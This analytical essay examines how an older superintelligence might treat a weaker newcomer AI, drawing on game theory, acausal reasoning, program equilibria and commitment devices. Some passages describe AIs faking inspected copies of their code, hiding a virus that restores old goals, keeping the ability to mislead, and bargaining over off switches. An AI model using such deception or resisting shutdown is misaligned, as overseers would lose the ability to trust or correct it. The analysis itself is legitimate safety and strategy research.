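A distant newcomer is in a better position, because it may have things an older civilisation can't easily invent. Scientific American's *Krugman’s Theory of Interstellar Trade* suggests that the best exports would be native products, including a planet's technology, knowledge, art and living things. Even a species skilled in genetic engineering would struggle to imagine everything that billions of years of evolution can produce. A newcomer AI could offer to share the biology of the planet where it arose, but if it had already covered that planet in factories,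 it might have destroyed its most valuable export.

On Earth, access may be worth more than ideas. A newcomer might run a country's power grid, know how to get into a rival's computers, or have the trust of people who would never deal with the older AI. In the 2026 scenario, Deep-2 gets twice Agent-4's share partly because it has the Chinese government's trust. Access loses its value once the newcomer hands it over, so a newcomer would do better to provide it as a continuing service than to give up all its passwords at the start. The older party might also learn to get the same access itself.

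Even a very weak newcomer could be a useful ally, but only if the older party had a serious rival. Suppose the older party and a rival are evenly matched in a contest over 100 units, and the newcomer can add one percentage point to the chances of whichever side it joins. The older party would have a 51% chance of winning with the newcomer's help and a 49% chance if the newcomer joined the rival. The newcomer's choice is therefore worth 2 units to the older party, even if the newcomer would have no chance of winning alone. The rival has just as much reason to bid for its help.

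Finally, the newcomer could offer not to do damage. Suppose that in the bargaining example it could destroy another 3 of the older party's units before it lost. The older party could then expect only 94 units from a fight, and peace would save 5.5 units. Splitting that saving equally would raise the newcomer's share from 1.75 units to 3.25, solely because it could do more damage.

A newcomer that offers only to refrain from harm is making a demand close to extortion. Unlike a newcomer that provides ideas or access, it can't leave the older party better off than if it had never existed. Concessions in return for restraint would give newcomers a reason to prepare sabotage and, on Earth, would also give people a reason to build more newcomers. Refusing every such demand might discourage further demands, but the older party would have to accept the damage whenever a newcomer carried out its threat.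 The older party could also attack before the newcomer could do much harm, so a newcomer that armed itself to get better terms might lose the chance to bargain at all.

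## The case for restraint because others may be watching or reasoning alike

An older party that could destroy a newcomer with almost no losses might still hold back if it feared someone stronger. That stronger party might be watching, or it might be using the same reasoning to decide whether to destroy the older party. Choosing an action based on what similar reasoners elsewhere will do, without any communication or physical influence, is called *acausal reasoning*.

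### A surrender arranged in advance

Scott Alexander's *The Demiurge's Older Brother* presents this idea as fiction. A new AI, 9-tsiak, wakes near the centre of the galaxy more than two billion years ago. The universe is already so old that 9-tsiak is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and it expects an older one to destroy it as a nuisance and possible competitor. It can't win a war, but over thousands of years it could build weapons terrible enough to make an enemy negotiate. Since it expects to negotiate eventually, it decides to start at once by simulating the older AI and bargaining with the simulation.

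The simulated older AI is also frightened. When it first woke, it knew no more about its rivals than 9-tsiak does now. Only one superintelligence can be first, so each of them, including the one that is first, should assume that it probably isn't. The oldest AI therefore spent its own first milliseconds working out how to surrender to something older.

It then describes two civilisations at a similar stage, 1,000 light years apart. A superintelligence that appears at one star can't tell whether the other star produced one at some point in the last 1,000 years. Each would do better if both followed a policy where the stronger protects the weaker one's goals as long as this isn't too inconvenient. They could merge their goals in a values handshake, or the stronger could leave the weaker one alone with its own star system.

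Finally, the older AI asks 9-tsiak to promise to spare civilisations that haven't yet built an AI. The older AI could never have existed if somebody had destroyed its own makers, so it threatens to destroy any superintelligence that won't make this promise. 9-tsiak agrees, and also promises to send no signals or probes to such civilisations and to hide its large engineering works from them.

9-tsiak conducts this negotiation entirely in its own mind, and the agreement will protect it only if a real older AI reasons as the simulated one did. So the story's argument is a prediction about how powerful AIs would behave when they met.

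### What the promise is worth

Suppose two AIs each have an even chance of being the stronger. Without a promise, the stronger takes everything, which is worth 1, and the weaker gets nothing. Each can expect 0.5. Now suppose both follow a policy of leaving the weaker a tenth. If an AI values every unit of resources equally, it can expect:

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

The promise has gained it nothing. But if the AI has diminishing returns and values resources by their square root, it can expect:

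½ × √0.9 + ½ × √0.1 ≈ 0.63

The promise works like insurance: an AI that turns out to be rich gives a little to one that would otherwise have nothing. One of the story's readers pointed out that an AI that only wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would not want this insurance, because it would prefer a 50.001% chance of a whole universe of paperclips to the certainty of half a universe.

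An AI that values every unit equally could still gain from the promise for other reasons. If a fight would destroy a tenth of everything, each AI could expect 0.5 with the promise but only 0.45 without it. The two might also want different things, and if the tenth that the stronger AI gives up is worth twice as much to the weaker one, each can expect 0.55 with the promise, even if a fight would destroy nothing.

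All these figures assume that the chances are even. If an AI has a chance p of being the stronger and values resources by their square root, promising a share s to the weaker is better than promising nothing when:

p√(1 − s) + (1 − p)√s > p

| Chance of being the stronger | Best share to promise | Share above which promising nothing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
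| 99% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 1 millionth | 4 millionths |

An AI that is 90% sure it is the stronger party should not promise the weaker one a tenth of what it holds. If it is 99.9% sure, it should promise no more than four millionths. In the earlier example, where the older party holds 1,000,000 units, that is 4 units. This would cover the 1 unit the newcomer would be allowed under containment, but not the 100 units it would take if left alone.

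### When the older party knows it is stronger

An older party will often know that it is stronger long before it has to keep its promise of restraint. On Earth, an AI that controls most of the world's chips would have little doubt that it was stronger than a newcomer in one data centre. The promise was worth making while the AI might have been the weaker one and needed protection, but now keeping it would only limit what the AI can do.

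Philosophers have studied a similar choice in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. In one version both boxes are transparent, so you can see the million before you choose. *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticises a theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, defends taking both boxes because this guarantees you $1,000 more than taking one. But almost everyone who takes only one box leaves with a million, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it works out for the agent, so they think taking one box is rational.

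An older party that can see its own superiority is like somebody in Newcomb's problem who can already see the million dollars. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it should keep to the policy that would have served it best before it knew it was stronger, but if their critic is right, it should take the newcomer's resources. Philosophers have not settled this disagreement, and nobody knows which side an alien superintelligence would take.

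Evolution or competition might not favour restraint towards the newcomer either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an action can be best by the standard of an acausal decision theory without helping the agents who take it to acquire more resources. The parties that come to dominate their regions may therefore be ones that never promised restraint, or that broke their promises.

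An AI could avoid the problem by changing its own code while it was still uncertain, so that it would have to keep the promise later. But it would have to act in time. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which rival powers make no deals before an intelligence explosion, and once one of them pulls ahead, it is too late to negotiate and the losers get nothing. On Earth, an AI that overtook its rivals within weeks might have very little time in which it was both intelligent enough to make the promise and uncertain enough to want to.

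Even the strongest AI on Earth can't be sure that nobody elsewhere is stronger. If it knows it can defeat a newcomer, it has no reason to insure itself against that newcomer, but it still has reason to fear a third party. That fear justifies restraint only if the AI's treatment of the newcomer affects, or is at least evidence about, how the third party will treat the AI.

### Promises to beings that never exist

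When the older AI in Alexander's story asks 9-tsiak to spare civilisations without AI, 9-tsiak replies that beings that don't exist have no leverage. The older AI answers with the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller stranded in the desert meets a driver who will take him to town only if she can tell that he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town he no longer needs her, but only travellers who would pay anyway get the lift. The older AI says it will likewise carry out its threat even though its own makers are already safe, because it wants to be the kind of AI whose makers others would have spared.

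But the driver can study the traveller before deciding, whereas a superintelligence that found a planet of intelligent animals would have to predict what kind of AI they might build in a million years, and whether that AI would have punished it. If it destroyed the animals, that AI would never exist to punish anyone.

In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) gives a version of this objection that applies to any deal made before the parties exist. Suppose you learn that there was an even chance of somebody with completely different values being born in your place. You might have agreed beforehand that whoever was born would do something for the other's values. But you could not have agreed to anything before you existed, and now that you exist, you have nothing to gain from agreeing.

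He allows two exceptions. An AI might agree if it thought it could be a simulation that somebody was running to negotiate the deal, or if a large network of existing agents had committed to enforcing it.

Even a few enforcers could deter an attack. Suppose an older party with 1,000,000 units of resources could gain 10 more by destroying a young civilisation. If it valued every unit equally, a one-in-100,000 chance of losing everything to an enforcer would cancel the gain. But the enforcers would have to find out what it had done and be willing to fight it.

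A reader of the story, writing as Loquat, doubted that anyone would be willing to fight an AI that conquers young civilisations. After many conquests, the AI may have grown strong enough to win the war, and the enforcers would be risking their lives for beings that will one day compete with them. Loquat thought an AI might do better to make peace with any AIs it met and conquer civilisations that hadn't built one yet. Existing AIs would then be acting like a cartel that keeps new competitors out of the market.

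Another reader suggested the opposite promise, to kill every younger AI and every civilisation that might build one. If everyone did this, an AI that was still alive could conclude that it was the oldest. But an older one might not have reached it yet. In the story's example of two stars, 1,000 years could pass before either AI learned that the other existed, so surviving for the first few centuries would prove very little.

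### The cosmic host as a watcher

Bostrom's cosmic host could be the network of enforcers that Armstrong's exception requires. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways one could exist. If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it would count as a host. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, and some theories in physics imply that there are many other universes. A god or superintelligences that humans build later would also count.

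Most of these beings could never reach an older party in our galaxy. But Bostrom suggests that a host could influence places it doesn't control by making its own actions depend on what it predicts others will do. Suppose an older party wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, wherever they are. A host in another universe could make paperclips only if it predicted that the older party would spare newcomers. The older party would then have a reason to spare newcomers, even though it and the host would never exchange a signal. This would not work on an older party that cared only about its own galaxy.

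Bostrom also explains why a host might want a new superintelligence to exist. It would be better than humans at working out what the host wanted and acting on it, which would give the host more influence over the newcomer's region. A newcomer wholly devoted to the host's wishes would even switch itself off if it concluded that the host would prefer this, so the host would have little to lose by letting it emerge. A quarrelsome newcomer would offer no such safeguard and might disrupt arrangements that others had kept for millions of years.

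In Bostrom's earlier example of the galaxies, one galaxy for certain is worth 1 on the square-root scale, and a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies is worth 0.1. A newcomer with diminishing returns would therefore rather settle than fight for more. A newcomer without diminishing returns would value both options equally, so slightly better odds would make it prefer to fight. Bostrom suggests that it could be technically easier to give an AI goals that limited resources can satisfy than to align it fully with what humans want.

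He also describes a case in which a host might welcome a newcomer that always wanted more. If almost every AI that escaped its makers' control ended up with the same goal, a host made up of such AIs would gain an ally. But the goal would have to be exactly the same. If each AI wanted high reward for itself, the newcomer would be no use to the others.

None of this shows that the host would want an older party to tolerate every newcomer. Bostrom lists several ways a cosmic order might weigh its members' wishes. If each civilisation had one vote, a newcomer would have as much say as the older party. If votes were proportional to the energy each controlled, a newcomer controlling 100 units would have a ten-thousandth as much say as an older party controlling 1,000,000. Earlier civilisations might also get extra votes for having arrived first. A host that valued order might reward the older party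 for destroying a quarrelsome newcomer.

Fear of the host would restrain an older party only if six conditions held. The host must exist, and its members must reason in ways that others can predict, coordinate across enormous distances, and have stable preferences about places they don't control. Those preferences must give the older party a reason to obey, and the older party must be able to work out what they are. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be about 26%. Bostrom's many routes to a host make the first condition more likely but have little effect on the others.

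Advanced civilisations may have no interest in what happens outside their own territory, or the strongest may impose a rule because doing so takes little effort. Such a rule would last only as long as it suited the strongest, so an older party could not rely on it for protection if somebody stronger arrived.

An older superintelligence might know far more than humans do about whether a host exists. Good evidence of one could give it a powerful reason for restraint. Humans have no such evidence, so they can't yet use the idea to predict much about how an older party would behave.

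### Cooperation between similar reasoners

A party might also show restraint because its own choice is evidence of what others will choose. Whether this is a good reason depends on which of two theories of rational choice is right. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that evidential decision theory recommends the action that would give you the best prospects if you took it. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best prospects when you hold fixed everything outside your control. If another agent thinks exactly as you do, your choice is strong evidence of what it will choose, even though you can't influence it.

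Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* illustrates this with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each write "C" or "D" without consulting the others. Each C earns the other 19 people $2 apiece, and each D earns the person who wrote it $5. Everyone gets $38 if all 20 write C, but only $5 if all write D. Yet whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by writing D than by writing C.

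A causal decision theorist would therefore write D. An evidential decision theorist would ask how much more likely each of the others is to write C if she does. Each percentage point of difference is worth 38 cents to her, because it applies to all 19 of them. She does better by writing C if the difference is more than about 13 percentage points. With a million other players, a difference of more than 2.5 in a million would be enough.

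Oesterheld argues that a very large universe or multiverse contains enough similar reasoners for even weak correlations between their decisions to matter. This idea is also called evidential cooperation in large worlds. He imagines an agent that wants only to reduce suffering, in a world where hardly any remains. It can add 1 unit to its own goal or 100 units to the goals of agents elsewhere who want other things, such as art or knowledge. Helping them is evidence that similar agents with other goals will reduce suffering in their own worlds, where much more of it remains.

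This argument for restraint works even if the newcomer can't return the favour. Oesterheld argues that an agent should also help those who can't help it, because its choice may correlate with the choices of others who can. An older party could therefore spare a newcomer because doing so would be evidence that someone stronger would spare the older party.

In the earlier example, leaving a harmless newcomer alone uses 95 more units than destroying it. Suppose the older party thinks there is a 1% chance that it will meet a stronger party able to take all of its 1,000,000 units. If it values every unit equally, it should spare the newcomer only if doing so makes mercy from the stronger party at least 0.95 percentage points more likely. Sparing the newcomer may not raise the chance of mercy even that much, because the older and stronger parties may have evolved around different stars and have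 nothing in common except that both are powerful.

One reply is that everyone who might face somebody stronger has the same choice about whether to spare somebody weaker, so very intelligent minds may reach the same answer. But some may use causal decision theory, and others may be so sure of their strength that they never consider the matter. *Acausal trade: being unusual* (2017) raises the possibility that no acausal trade will happen if every agent is unusual enough and has distinct enough goals. A shortage of partners also tends to get worse, because those who remain have less to gain and so contribute less.

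For an older party that cares only about its own survival, the relevant correlation is between its choice and that of the one stronger party it may actually meet. It gains nothing if a million distant civilisations show mercy to others, so the size of the universe doesn't solve this problem. An older party that wants something to exist everywhere, such as knowledge or paperclips, can gain from the choices of all those civilisations, so a weaker correlation is enough.

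Oesterheld thinks the idea has few implications for agents on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. Two AIs that could inspect each other's code, for example, would learn much more from the code. He also argues that an agent gains this kind of benefit only by helping others who reason in the same way. The older party would have no such reason to spare a newcomer that would destroy anyone weaker than itself.

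Soares has argued that decision theory will not save humans from an AI that doesn't care about them, and Matolcsi replies in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). An agent that cooperates because of a correlation is still trying to get as much of what it wants as it can. If its choice is no evidence of what others will choose, it has no reason to be generous. The LessWrong entry *acausal trade* adds that the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger. Oesterheld's argument also requires a benefit, but allows it to come from someone other than the newcomer.

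### Rules that many parties could agree on

An older party may be unable to identify anyone to bargain with, but it could still ask which rules a wide range of powerful agents would accept. If it expected others to follow a rule whenever they expected it to follow the same rule, they could all benefit without making any deals.

This seems to lead to an endless regress, because each party's choice depends on its prediction of the other's. If each tried to simulate the other in full, neither simulation would ever finish. The parties avoid this if they instead use mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour.

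Let x be the statement that every party in a group spares those weaker than itself, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose each party follows the rule that it will spare the weak if it can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". Together, their rules guarantee that □(□x → x) → x. A result in logic known as Payor's lemma then shows that they will all spare the weak:

1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, x is true" must also be true.
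2. So any proof of x can be turned into a proof of that conditional statement. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. The parties' rules say that x follows from □(□x → x). Combining this with the second step gives □x → x.
4. The third step is itself a proof of □x → x, so □(□x → x) is true.
5. By the parties' rules, x is true.

The proof is a few lines long, however intelligent the parties are. But it assumes that they all follow the rule and know enough about one another to use that fact in a proof. It gives an older party no reason to adopt the rule, and it doesn't protect newcomers from a party that destroys them regardless of what it can prove.

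The parties would also have to agree on what to protect. Many different kinds of agents might accept a rule against entering another's territory without its consent, since nearly all have some boundary they want others to respect. This rule would clearly benefit a newcomer that had built its own machines around an empty star. But a newcomer on Earth might run on chips that belonged to the older AI, which could then claim that the newcomer had crossed the boundary first. And humans have had rules about other people's homes and borders for thousands of years, yet still often break them when they are strong enough.

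### The possibility of a test

A stronger party might test how an AI treats the weak. According to Matolcsi, Rolf Nelson made the earliest known proposal of this kind in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed the idea as "anthropic capture".

In Matolcsi's version, humans who succeed in building a safe superintelligence use some of their resources to simulate worlds in which an AI is about to take over. They give ten planets in the real universe to any AI that leaves the simulated humans free on Earth, and at most a server to run on to any that harms them. An AI that has really taken over the Earth can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. By sparing humanity, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated.

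If the AI values every planet equally and thinks the chance of a test is s, sparing humanity is better when:

10s > 1 − s

So s must be more than one in 11, or about 9%. If the reward were 1,000 planets, a chance of about one in 1,000 would be enough. An older party that gave up 95 units by sparing a newcomer could make the same calculation. For a reward of 950 units, it would also need a chance of about 9%.

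Soares doubts that humans could offer enough. If their success depended on 75 coincidences, each with an even chance, they would succeed in only about one in 38 billion trillion of the possible worlds that branch off from ours. Even by giving away everything they had there, they would struggle to secure a single star for the other worlds. Matolcsi thinks the chance of success is far higher. He adds that the AI could consider worlds that branched off from ours 200 years ago, in which humanity's prospects might have been quite different.

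Soares also objects that the successful humans might prefer to use their resources for something else. Matolcsi replies that only a few of them would have to contribute, and promises to contribute himself if he gets the chance.

The test is designed for a young AI, which Matolcsi wants to bind itself to spare humans before it is intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real. A civilisation that has spread across a galaxy would be much harder to simulate and would have had millions of years to look for signs of a simulation, so it may be nearly certain that nobody is testing it. But if it bound itself to spare the weak when it was young, it might still keep that promise long after losing its original reason for making it.

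An older AI on Earth would also have to guess what the simulators wanted. In Matolcsi's test, the simulators would reward an AI for sparing humans, on conditions that include stopping anyone from building another dangerous AI. If the older AI thought it was in this test, it would have a reason to suppress a newcomer.

Suppose the older party thinks there is a 15% chance of a test that rewards sparing the newcomer and a 5% chance of one that rewards destroying it. With the same payoffs of ten planets and one, sparing the newcomer brings an expected gain of:

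10 × 0.15 − 10 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.80 = 0.2

If the chance of the opposite test were 10% instead of 5%, sparing the newcomer would lose an expected 0.25 planets. If the two tests were equally likely, they would cancel out, and the older party should decide as if there were no test.

A tester that rewards mercy and one that rewards suppressing newcomers need not be equally likely. Anyone who fears meeting a stronger party has a reason to reward mercy, while anyone who is already strong and wants to stay that way has a reason to reward suppression. An older party that can't tell which kind might be testing it could choose containment, which would keep the newcomer alive, as the first tester wants, and harmless, as the second wants.

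## Whether promises can hold between very unequal parties

If the newcomer is to live within the older party's reach, each side has to make a promise. The newcomer has to promise not to outgrow its place, even if it later becomes able to, and the older party has to promise not to take everything once the newcomer can no longer resist.

The older party doubts the newcomer's promise because the newcomer may no longer want to keep it once it is strong. This doubt is the usual motive for a preventive attack. The newcomer worries about what the older party will do once reassured. In the earlier example, the older party gave up 3.5 units to contain the newcomer and would have given up 5 to destroy it. Inspections make the newcomer's promise believable, but they can also show the older party what to target. If that reduces the 5 units to 1, an older party that simply minimises its losses will break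 its own promise and destroy the newcomer.

An off switch raises the same difficulty. Goldstein points out that an AI loses power by agreeing to let humans install one, so a bargain over the switch is itself a bargain over a shift in power. Once the switch is installed, the AI has only the humans' promise not to use it.

### Disagreement about who would win

The two sides may also disagree about how strong each of them is. Goldstein expects this to be especially a problem between humans and AIs. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, the two have never fought a war they could learn from, and AIs often behave unexpectedly in new situations. The two sides might draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and each has a reason to bluff.

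Between very unequal parties, even a small disagreement about who would win a fight can prevent a deal. Suppose a fight would destroy 2% of the resources at stake. If both sides think the newcomer has a 1% chance of winning, the older party expects about 97% from a fight and the newcomer about 1%, which leaves 2% to share. But if the newcomer thinks its chance is 5%, it won't settle for less than 4.9%, and their minimum demands add up to almost 102%.

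A gap of just over two percentage points between the two sides' estimates would have ruled out a deal. If a fight would destroy only 0.1% of the resources, a gap of just over a tenth of a point would rule one out. So if the older party's lead means a fight would destroy less, the two sides' estimates have to be closer for a deal to be possible.

An older superintelligence could probably estimate the newcomer's strength much better than humans could. It would still have to persuade the newcomer to accept that estimate, and the newcomer knows that the older party would call it weak whether or not that was true.

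### Programs that read each other

An AI's decisions come from a program, and another AI might be able to read it. Two AIs could therefore make promises that two governments can't. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each side might receive these payoffs:

| | Other side keeps the peace | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1. Now suppose each side submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a solution that Tennenholtz published in 2004. Both sides submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program's code is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. Both then get 3. If one side switches to any other program, its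 opponent attacks and it gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This is a *program equilibrium*.

Tennenholtz's program would attack an equally peaceful program that differed from it by one character. Oesterheld's 2019 version replaces the comparison with a simulation. With a small probability, say 1%, his program keeps the peace unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. The 1% chance prevents an endless regress, because one of the simulations eventually keeps the peace unconditionally, the simulation above copies it, and so on back to the two original programs. A program that always attacks gets 5 units 1% of the time and 1 unit otherwise, an average of 1.04 instead of a possible 3.

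These programs can hold a party only to a deal that it prefers to fighting. In the earlier bargaining example, the older party could expect 97 of 100 units from a fight, so it would never submit a program that left it with 96 when it could submit one that attacked. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) makes the related point that a conflict which seems wasteful to humans might not be wasteful for the AIs involved. In that case, being able to make binding promises wouldn't give them a reason to make one.

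### Whether the code is genuine

A program equilibrium also requires each side to know that the code it reads is the code that will make the other's decisions. In the same series of posts from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest that an AI could let the other side inspect copies of it until that side was satisfied that it understood the AI's commitments.

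One objection is that the copy may be fake. An AI that planned to break its promise could build a peaceful version of itself and hand that over. Or the copy might be genuine, but the AI could run other copies elsewhere with different instructions, or keep them in storage until a chosen date.

Inspectors could guard against this by reading the program directly from the machines that run it and by searching for other machines. An older AI on Earth might be able to inspect a newcomer confined to one data centre this way, but the newcomer could hardly inspect an opponent whose machines covered a planet. A third party that both trusted could run the two AIs on its own servers and certify their code, but it would have to be strong enough to refuse if the older AI told it to lie. Very intelligent AIs might find better ways both to prove that code is genuine and to fake it.

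Handing over a copy of itself is dangerous even for an honest AI. The recipient can search the copy for weaknesses or run it in isolation to learn what it knows. An older party that already has a copy of the newcomer also has less to lose by destroying the original.

### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

Some information would help prevent a war if its owner could reveal it safely. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first country offers the second a share, but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places. Suppose the first would gain 10 by striking the right place and lose 12 by striking the wrong one. If it has to guess, it expects to lose 1 on average, so it attacks neither.

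The second country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also find its weak point. So a strong country may keep them out. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely to be strong, it makes an offer too small for a strong country to accept. If the second country is strong, it refuses and they go to war.

A newcomer that has hidden copies of itself is in the same position. It could get better terms by proving that the copies exist, but the proof might show the older party where to find them.

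DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that reveals that side's secrets only if the opponent's device will reveal the opponent's secrets and carry out an agreed deal. The deal can include a ban on striking the weak point. If the opponent submits anything else, the device reveals nothing and punishes the opponent.

They prove that devices like these can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the others punished it, including efficient outcomes, which waste nothing on war. The result requires strong assumptions: both sides start with the same beliefs about what the other might be hiding, nobody can disclose anything false, the devices control what their owners do, and everyone can use a random signal that nobody can rig.

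DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how to build the devices as programs that simulate one another, like Oesterheld's. These leave a small margin for cheating: if the programs have a 1% chance of cooperating unconditionally at each step, a cheat can gain up to about 2% of the largest possible payoff. That may not matter between equals, but in the bargaining example, with 100 units at stake, 2% is 2 units, more than the 1.75 units the newcomer got from an equal split of the savings from peace. Protecting so small a share would require a much smaller margin, and therefore much longer chains of simulation.

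An AI that shares its code may reveal its secrets before any device has decided whether to disclose them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AIs in a secure box, where they can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. This needs no referee, but the newcomer still has to trust the box, and an older party with better engineers might know how to open it.

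Two further obstacles are greater between strangers. An AI's commitments may be implicit in a large neural network, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained AIs could understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated. A newcomer and an alien civilisation would have had no chance to do so. The two sides must also settle on the same deal. In the bargaining example, any share for the newcomer between 0.5 and 3 units could leave both better off than a fight. But if the newcomer's device is set to accept no less than 1.75 and the older party's to offer no more than 0.6, each side will punish the other.

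### Changing one's own goals

An AI might instead alter itself so that it wants to keep the bargain. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Alice treats it badly because she foresees that, once she had treated it well, it would gain nothing by rewarding her. But if the AI first changes its goals so that breaking its word would be very bad by its own standards, and Alice can see the change, she treats it well and gets her reward, and the AI ends up better off even by its old goals.

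Miller and colleagues think an AI will usually change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how others treat it, and others can observe its goals at least in part.

A newcomer that faces destruction easily meets the first two conditions, but an older party may meet neither. Miller and colleagues say that an AI far more powerful than anything around it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it, so they expect it to keep its goals. Changing goals can therefore support the newcomer's promise much better than the older party's. The exception is an older party that expects to meet equals later. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI that had taken over the solar system might treat life on Earth well so that peers elsewhere could learn something about its goals.

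The newcomer would serve its old goals even better if its change of goals only appeared permanent. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that adopts new goals but first hides a virus near its code that will later restore the old ones. Its new self would sincerely want to keep the promise and would use resources to search for the virus, and the older party would have to search too. If the older party missed the virus, it would be trusting an AI that would later break its promise despite meaning to keep it.

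A reputation for honesty offers less protection among agents that can rewrite themselves. An AI that breaks its word can change itself afterwards to win back trust, so it loses less by cheating.

A newcomer also wouldn't want to make itself unable to lie at all. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if it can't tell which it faces, it will only raid the fields. Suppose the AI loses 100 units if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. An AI that can't lie will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the AI loses 50 units on average. An AI that everyone knows can lie loses only 20, because the attacker remains unsure. A newcomer without hidden copies would likewise want the older party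 to remain unsure whether it had any, so it might bind itself to keep one promise while staying free to mislead the older party about everything else.

### Bonds, hostages and enforcers

The most detailed study of how a dominant party could bind itself, Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), is about states. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". The assurance is meant to stop those rivals from starting a war before the United States gains that advantage.

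A promise by a much stronger party may fail for two reasons. Overwhelming power may make today's incentives irrelevant, because a sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. The stronger party's intentions can also change, as new leaders take office or existing ones discover what they could get away with.

Accepting a loss now to show good intentions doesn't solve the first problem. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and an aggressive government would gain 100 by attacking its rival later. A peaceful government would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 110 because it also wants to survive long enough to attack. So an aggressive government would accept any loss that a peaceful one would.

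A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise works better, but it has to be at least 100. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be a large enough penalty. Voters might not punish a leader for a betrayal that benefited them, and a country that dominated the world might stop caring what others thought.

A penalty that would otherwise be large enough may still fail if intentions can change. If the rival would lose 100 by being trampled and 10 by starting the war, it should still start the war whenever it thinks a peaceful government is more than 10% likely to turn aggressive and trample it anyway.

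Patell and Guest think restraint is hardest to demonstrate when rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to trample them, and easier when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees an even chance that such an advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would get it, and an even chance that it would then attack. The overall chance of an attack is 12.5%. To bring that under 10%, the United States only has to lower the last of the three chances from 50% to below 40%. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise may not have to last for ever.

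This argument applies best to a newcomer that is about to overtake an older party, since the older party can still attack first. It applies less well to a newcomer already at the older party's mercy. Such a newcomer can't threaten a preventive war, so the older party has little reason to reassure it, except to persuade it to cooperate with inspections.

Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place something valuable with a third party and forfeit it by breaking its word. For example, it might keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them. The size of the bond needed depends on what the party would gain by cheating. Once inspections have made destruction easy, the older party in the earlier example would save only 2.5 units by destroying the newcomer, so a bond of 3 units, or three millionths of what it owns, would deter it.

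The newcomer's promise is much harder to secure this way. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of taking 500,000 units from the older party is worth 500 units on average, but the newcomer can pledge only its allowance of 1 unit.

The older party would have difficulty finding someone to hold the bond. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressor could use its new power to take the assets back by force, although it would have to strike the holder and the victim at once. An older party with no equals could do this easily. The newcomer could hold the bond itself, for example by controlling a switch that destroys 3 units of the older party's hardware. That would hardly threaten the older party, but the newcomer would have to be sure the switch was real and the hardware was worth as much as it seemed.

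Hostages work on the same principle. Goldstein argues that human armies limit their wars partly because each side has civilians and cities that the other could harm, whereas AIs may have nothing equivalent. Two AIs would at least both have computers to lose. But if they destroyed each other's computers one for one, a newcomer with 100 would lose them all, while an older party with a million would lose only a ten-thousandth of its own.

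A jointly built enforcer, like the fictional Consensus-1, would remove the need for a third party. Patell and Guest describe simpler devices that might partly serve the same purpose. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It has to detect whether an attack has happened, and both sides have a reason to fool it. A weapon that switches itself off outside a fixed area has to detect only its own location, so this limit may be easier to agree on and harder to cheat. An older party could restrict its guards in this way, allowing them to destroy probes that left the newcomer's star system but not machines inside it.

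Another device would automatically cut the power to a country's key military data centres if that country struck first, though a false alarm could be disastrous. Patell and Guest compare this device to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a participant's complaint would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

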